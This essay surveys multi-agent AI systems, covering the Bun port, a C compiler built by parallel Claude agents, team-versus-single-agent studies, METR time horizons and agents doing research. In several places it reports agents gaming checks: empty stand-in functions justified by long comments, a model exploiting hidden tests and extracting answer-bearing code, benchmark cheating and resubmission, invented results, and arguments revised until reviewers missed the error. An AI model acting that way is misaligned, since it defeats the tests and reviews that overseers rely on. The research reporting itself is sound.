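The first attempt to translate all the files went wrong within about two minutes. The copies shared one working directory, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Giving each copy its own directory would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and used four directories with 16 copies in each.

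Later, when Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, copies replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The compiler couldn't have caught this, because an empty function compiles. The test suite could have caught many of the stand-ins, but only much later.

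The port also introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a check that some condition holds) in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent that the port used is left out of the version that users receive. One such assertion contained a necessary step, which therefore ran during development but not in the released version. A reviewer comparing the two programs line by line would not have seen a difference there.

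Another fault was a failed hand-over. One unit set a storage size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but no later phase did. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.

### A compiler built without existing code

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a project from early 2026 in which he asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The copies had no existing program to translate. Carlini wanted the compiler to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is a hard test for any compiler.

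| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 535,496 lines of working Zig | A description of the goal, compiler tests |
| Copies at once | Up to 64 | 16 |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Code produced | About 1 million lines added | 100,000 lines |
| Text generated | 690 million tokens | 140 million tokens |
| Cost at list prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Test results | Whole suite passed | 99% on most suites |

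No agent was in charge of the compiler. Each agent chose the next obvious problem, claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder, solved it and merged the result with the others' work. It then started a new session with no memory of the previous one, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress. Ought's relay had a similar design, but its players had no list of failing tests from which to choose a small next task.

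Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because it was a single test that either passed or failed. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. Suppose that the kernel had 1,000 files and the new compiler compiled one of them wrongly. An agent could compile 900 randomly chosen files with GCC and the other 100 with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the miscompiled file had to be among the 100, and about seven more tests, each halving the number of possible files, would find it. Agents with different random selections found different faults, so they could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when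 the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, but it relies on GCC for part of the code that starts Linux on an ordinary PC. That part is in an old 16-bit format and must fit within 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version took more than 60. Even with all its optimisations switched on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

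Chris Lattner, who created a widely used family of compiler tools, reviewed the code. According to Willison, Lattner found it more like a competent textbook implementation than an experimental research compiler, and thought that automating coding makes design more important.

Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real program. Much of the progress therefore came from better models. Neither Carlini nor Sumner gave a single agent the same budget, which would be needed to learn how much using a team of agents contributed.

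### One agent or many on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on smaller tasks, testing one agent against four kinds of team with nine models from three companies. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had a leader who handed out work and checked the results, while the members of a decentralised team debated as equals. A hybrid team had a leader and also let its members talk to each other. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so each member of a team had less computation than the single agent.

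| Tasks | One agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Repairing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
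| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the best team in finance scored 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%.

Records of the runs show why the results differ so much. In finance, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the leader combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered none of them in depth. In Minecraft, making a wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in place and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. The first two had almost nothing to do, and their messages used up computation that the third needed.

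Teams generally lost ground where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues regard this as their best-supported finding, but the table contains exceptions. A decentralised team gained a little at office work, where one agent scored 62.9%, and a centralised team lost badly on command-line tasks, where one agent scored 34.4%. Larger teams also spent more of their effort talking. The number of turns rose with the number of agents n roughly as

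(n + 0.5)^1.724,

so doubling a large team more than triples the turns.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure measures extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3 across the different kinds of team.

For software, the study shows no benefit from a team. The best team was 1.1 points behind on average, but the study can't establish a loss that small because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 repair tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points for each.

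Later studies have mostly agreed that a team of agents is worth using only in special circumstances. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. When allowed the same amount of thinking, the single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless something impaired its use of its context.

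*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on five software tasks, including writing code and finding security flaws. Teams of agents improved average accuracy at finding security flaws. But of the 66 set-ups with the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost, 59 used a single agent or a plain query.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) reports that single agents did about as well as teams, and sometimes better, on two code review tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the single agent because it could use every tool, while each team member had only one. A language model also did much of the grading.

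The best team size depends on the measure used. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, but total token use rose with every added agent. Low token use per agent also doesn't mean that the application is good.

These findings don't conflict with the Bun port. At about ten tokens a line, the Zig code comes to more than five million tokens, too many for a single context to hold comfortably. According to the comparison on linked facts, teams may help in such conditions. Running Sumner's 64 copies at the same time made the port fast, since 64 copies over 11 days can do as much as 704 days of work for one copy. Splitting the port into small pieces, each done in a fresh context and checked, made it feasible for the model at all. One copy that took the pieces in turn could in principle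 have produced a similar port in about two years. In terms of capability amplification, it would have made just as many runs, and the extra reach comes from how the runs are combined.

### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines the causes of failure in seven popular multi-agent systems. The researchers developed a classification of 14 failure types, in three groups, from 150 records of runs, then applied it to more than 1,600. Expert annotators agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

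| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Agents disregard part of the task, repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Agents don't ask for missing information, ignore a colleague's message or drift off the task |
| Verification | 23.5% | Agents finish too early, or check the result badly or not at all |

About two thirds of the failures are thus of kinds that could also affect a single agent, such as repeating a step or skipping a check. Sumner's workflows dealt with several of these problems directly. A list of remaining errors made it clear when to stop, and separate reviewers made it hard to skip the checking. The table counts how often each failure occurred, but it can't show how many runs would have succeeded without it. Most of the records also come from models that are now old.

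*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers a larger collection of 3,211 failed runs and 26 specific kinds of failure. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category. Poor sharing of information was among the rarest labels, although Ought's programmers struggled with it most. The tasks may explain the difference, since there is little information to pass on when answering a short question, while a forgotten placeholder in a large program can cause problems much later.

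### What METR's time horizon measures

One agent can also complete a project without dividing it, if the agent can keep working for long enough. METR, a research group, measures this ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time than the expert.

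METR gives each model over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, the chance is 80% for tasks of three hours and 20% for tasks of 48 hours.

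The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

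To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones. For many of the long ones, METR has had to guess how much time a person would need. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is therefore wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

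Cheating has made the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs.

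METR (2026) relied on just five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A longer time horizon is not by itself evidence for amplification. METR runs a model in a simple loop in which it thinks, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most of the measurements used the same standard set-up. No team of agents divides the task, so when the horizon rises from one model to the next, the most likely cause is a better base model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes most of the growth to models becoming more reliable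 and better at reasoning and using tools.

METR also deliberately leaves out work that is easy to divide. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The Bun port might have taken three people a year, but it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 has a three-year horizon, because most of the port consisted of thousands of much shorter jobs.

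A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR takes its times from skilled people who are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. It has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that the gap is large and growing. He reports that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. His criticism applies more to the forecasts people build on the chart than to the measurements themselves.

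### Tests, interfaces and a reference version

Both projects show that when work is divided among agents, a good test must detect a failure and help locate it. The Linux kernel's failure to start was always easy to see, but it gave all 16 agents the same task, so they got stuck. Using GCC to trace the failure to particular files helped.

Interfaces reduce what each unit needs to know about the rest of the program. In microtask programming, short descriptions of functions served this purpose. Sumner's table of memory lifetimes did the same for facts scattered across many files. The work was harder to divide where no clean boundary existed. For example, some of Bun's new packages had circular dependencies, and a workflow had to work out where the code causing them belonged before the repairs could continue.

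A working reference version shows how a program should behave in cases that nobody thought to write down. Some of Bun's functions read text two bytes at a time, and the Zig code ignored a stray byte at the end, but the first Rust version crashed. A specification might never mention this case, but the old program showed the behavior users were relying on, and Sumner's team restored it. GCC served a similar purpose for the C compiler, which therefore wasn't built from a specification alone.

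Some requirements apply to a whole program and can't be assigned to any part of it. When the 16-bit code came out at almost twice the permitted size, no single file was at fault, so there was none to assign to an agent. Compiling with GCC could show that a smaller version was possible, but using it for half the code wouldn't reveal a mistake in the other half. Speed, consistent design and maintainability are often whole-program requirements too. To meet them, an agent may have to change many parts at once and understand well how they work together. Carlini's agents kept breaking working code when they made such changes.

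A new product has no earlier version to copy, and someone has to find out what users want before anyone can write tests for it. Lee points out that goals at work often change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. Sumner and Carlini each set a goal at the start and kept it throughout. Even so, after all of Bun's tests passed, Sumner merged the Rust version into the main code but wasn't yet confident enough to release it.

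## Open-ended research by AI agents

In research, unlike in the two software projects, the question may change halfway through, and nobody can write a test suite for a discovery in advance. By 2026, agents could do nearly all the engineering this work requires. They also did well at research when a computer could score every attempt, but badly when somebody had to judge whether a result was worth having.

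### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't find the answers on the web. Researchers who had written each paper, and had spent months on its question, reviewed the agent's work. Ordinary conference review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

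One question was whether a language model's personality can be measured and controlled as a position in a space of traits, by changing the model's parameters. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and the true outcomes may arrive too late to reveal the drop. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the inner workings of this kind of model and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

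Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for experiments. It could delegate work to subagents, which makes this a case of run-time amplification. It could also get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

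The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the other a 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found its methods hard to justify. The agent had apparently picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the test may exaggerate how far its personality has changed. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. Africa was interested in the agent's finding that training a model only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

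In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none made a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, knew from experience that those signals don't work, but he called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent recommended an alarm that did not use the model's inner workings, and Nguyen thought this proposal repeated earlier research.

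### Giving up too early and too late

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the reviewers' own first approaches, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so each hasty rejection left them with less interesting ideas.

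After that, neither agent changed direction. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have asked a subagent to start over without knowing about the failed approach, but they rarely did. Both finished with more than half of their model-call budget unused.

To check whether the software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Whenever the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a new review. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It used real data, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

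The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The verdicts were so clear that bias probably doesn't explain them. However, the agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Two questions are also too few to show how often agents would fail at others. As with any run-time system, the failure is evidence only against these models with this way of organising the work.

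### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its task was to find training methods that reduce known faults in small language models. The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise).

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a ranking of all methods so far, then proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected methods that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

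The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The final score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Leaving either benchmark unchanged gives zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

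The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the faults, the trained models did better in almost every case. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to others.

| | Research questions | Known faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
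| Goal | A paper good enough for NeurIPS | A higher score on several benchmarks |
| Final judge | An author of the original paper | A program, including tests hidden from the agents |
| Time for the agents | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Time for the people | Months, with revisions | Up to eight hours, with no revisions |

With a measurable target, an agent learned within about half an hour of training whether an idea worked, and had an objective reason to drop it if it didn't. Every round began in a fresh session, but the ranking made hand-overs easy because the agent could see which method was best and copy its code without reading the whole history. Variety mattered less than one might expect, since scores kept rising while the range of ideas narrowed slightly over time.

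Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. Under this scoring rule, a promising idea that fails on one benchmark gets zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Kirgis and colleagues' comparison instead favored the people, who had months to work on the questions while the agents had six days.

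People had also done much of the work before the agents started, by identifying the faults and building reliable benchmarks for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, and that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even with good benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

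### Google's AI co-mathematician

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, although finding an error can be hard. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides mathematical projects among agents. The paper explains the system with a version of the moving sofa problem, in which the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can get round both left and right turns in a corridor.

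The user talks to a project coordinator, which asks what result would be useful and agrees on a list of goals with them. It gives each goal to a separate coordinator. One searches the literature for methods, another designs a program to calculate an upper limit on the area, and a third runs the program once it is ready. Each can create subagents to write code or attempt proofs, and all of them share files. A coordinator can mark its report as finished only after every AI reviewer has approved it. If the calculation is too slow, the project coordinator asks the user for a better way to rule out cases.

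The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to solve an open problem about finite groups. A group can be described by generators and rules. For example, the generator a with the rule a⁶ = 1 gives a group of six elements, and without that rule the group would be infinite. Adding the rule a¹² = 1 doesn't change the group, so removing it again would leave the group finite. The problem was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one rule makes the group infinite.

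The system tried to prove this and to disprove it at the same time. The attempt to disprove it produced descriptions without the required property, but the coordinator recognised that the same groups might have other descriptions with it. During review, one agent noticed a method that could prove the statement, and the coordinator changed direction. A reviewer then found a gap in the proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw that its strategy was very clever and realised how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the complete proof, which Lackenby then generalised.

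The agents changed their plan without being told to, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do. But Lackenby recognised the value of an argument that the system had marked as wrong. He thought the system works best when the user knows the subject.

Dividing the work also created problems. An agent that can't repair an argument may keep revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the error. In other cases, agents and reviewers disagree endlessly and their reasoning gets worse. Zheng and colleagues say the models' judgement about unexpected difficulties is still far worse than people's.

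### A better team or a better model

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, gives a rough idea of how much such a team adds. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it, says that AI systems solved about 2% of the problems when it launched in December 2024. Scores reached 10 to 25% within months, though people had expected them to stay below 5%. In May 2025, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians together to write a harder set, Tier 4. They aimed for problems that a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc.

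For this test, the co-mathematician received only the question and had up to 48 hours to give a final answer. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19% alone, or about nine problems. The 23 included three that no previously tested system had solved.

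Only part of this gain came from dividing the work. The co-mathematician had no limit on model calls or tokens, while Epoch AI's usual tests limit tokens. It could also search the literature and store its programs permanently. In a separate test, it solved a tiling problem by converting it into one that existing software could handle, after single model calls had attempted a much harder theoretical solution.

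The team more than doubled the score of the model it used, but stronger individual models have raised FrontierMath scores too. Epoch AI generally tests models with the same standard set-up, so the earlier rise from 2% to between 10 and 25% probably came mostly from better models. This fits the pattern in the earlier software projects. But a score published under a model's name can include the work of a team. For example, the "ultra" setting that Kirgis and colleagues used for GPT-5.6 Sol starts several agents. Separating the two kinds of gain would require testing successive models both alone and in the same team, with the same limit on tokens.

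FrontierMath problems are bounded tasks, however hard they are. A system could solve all of them, and so show great skill at answering questions, without having to choose which questions to work on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI systems. The figures come from company records that outsiders can't inspect, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead.

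OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents in its research organisation now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

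Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. "Leads" is AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher. None was at AL5, which would require Claude to identify the problem as well as solve it.

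Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the September figure in mid-October.

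Much of the work AI agents do doesn't directly speed up research. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. But in its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the speed had doubled, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). People may overestimate their gains, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Faster coding can also shift the delay to another stage. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

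### Choosing, judging and giving up

People chose the overall question in all the main experiments above, so whether agents could find questions worth years of work is largely untested. The available evidence concerns smaller choices. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas gave no advantage, but all the agents had the same benchmarks, so someone had already decided what counted as progress.

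Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person made. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This increase is evidence against a fixed limit on research judgement. However, choosing the next step is a narrower skill than choosing a project, because the session already has a purpose.

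At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what agents write, and people still set the priorities. The small share is weak evidence on its own, because an important decision may take only a sentence. OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions is better evidence that people still do the high-level planning, but it doesn't show that agents couldn't learn to do it.

Agents can often notice that a result is wrong. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. When a replication seemed to overturn the finding about tables, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The AI reviewer also raised Nguyen's main criticism, that failure with six hand-designed measures doesn't prove that no signal exists.

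The agents were much worse at recognising that a result was dull or that a fault was fatal. Their reviews listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all equal weight. In many reviews, they also chose "weak reject" where the human experts saw no case for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case training could use their reviews as a reward. But the reviewing subagent saw only bad papers and rejected them all, so the experiment can't show whether it would have recognised a good one. Testing it on a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would help settle this.

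Even a fairly good reviewer may not be good enough for training. Within a single project, the co-mathematician's agents sometimes learned to satisfy their reviewers without fixing their mistakes. Training a model on many thousands of reviews could strengthen that habit. A real test of whether a finding matters may take years. Research judgement is partly tacit, and practising it this way gives much slower and less reliable feedback than playing Go.

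Knowing when to drop a plan seems less clearly out of reach, because it depends heavily on how the work is organised. Chen and colleagues' agents could see from the ranking when another method was better. Lackenby's system pursued a proof and a disproof together, so giving up on one didn't end the project. For questions without a score, a designer could require a fresh subagent to propose a new approach after several bad reviews. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could have done this but didn't, which suggests that requiring it might help.

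Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they asked a model to improve the organisation itself. After trial runs, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to correct the weaknesses in the agents' set-up. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them solved the main problems. Keeping notes may not be enough either. In an Epoch AI experiment that Kirgis and colleagues describe, leading models could write down lessons from a complex board game, but they played no better after 30 attempts.

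More capable units may still overcome some of these weaknesses. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and wrote much worse papers, though with the same kinds of failure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.
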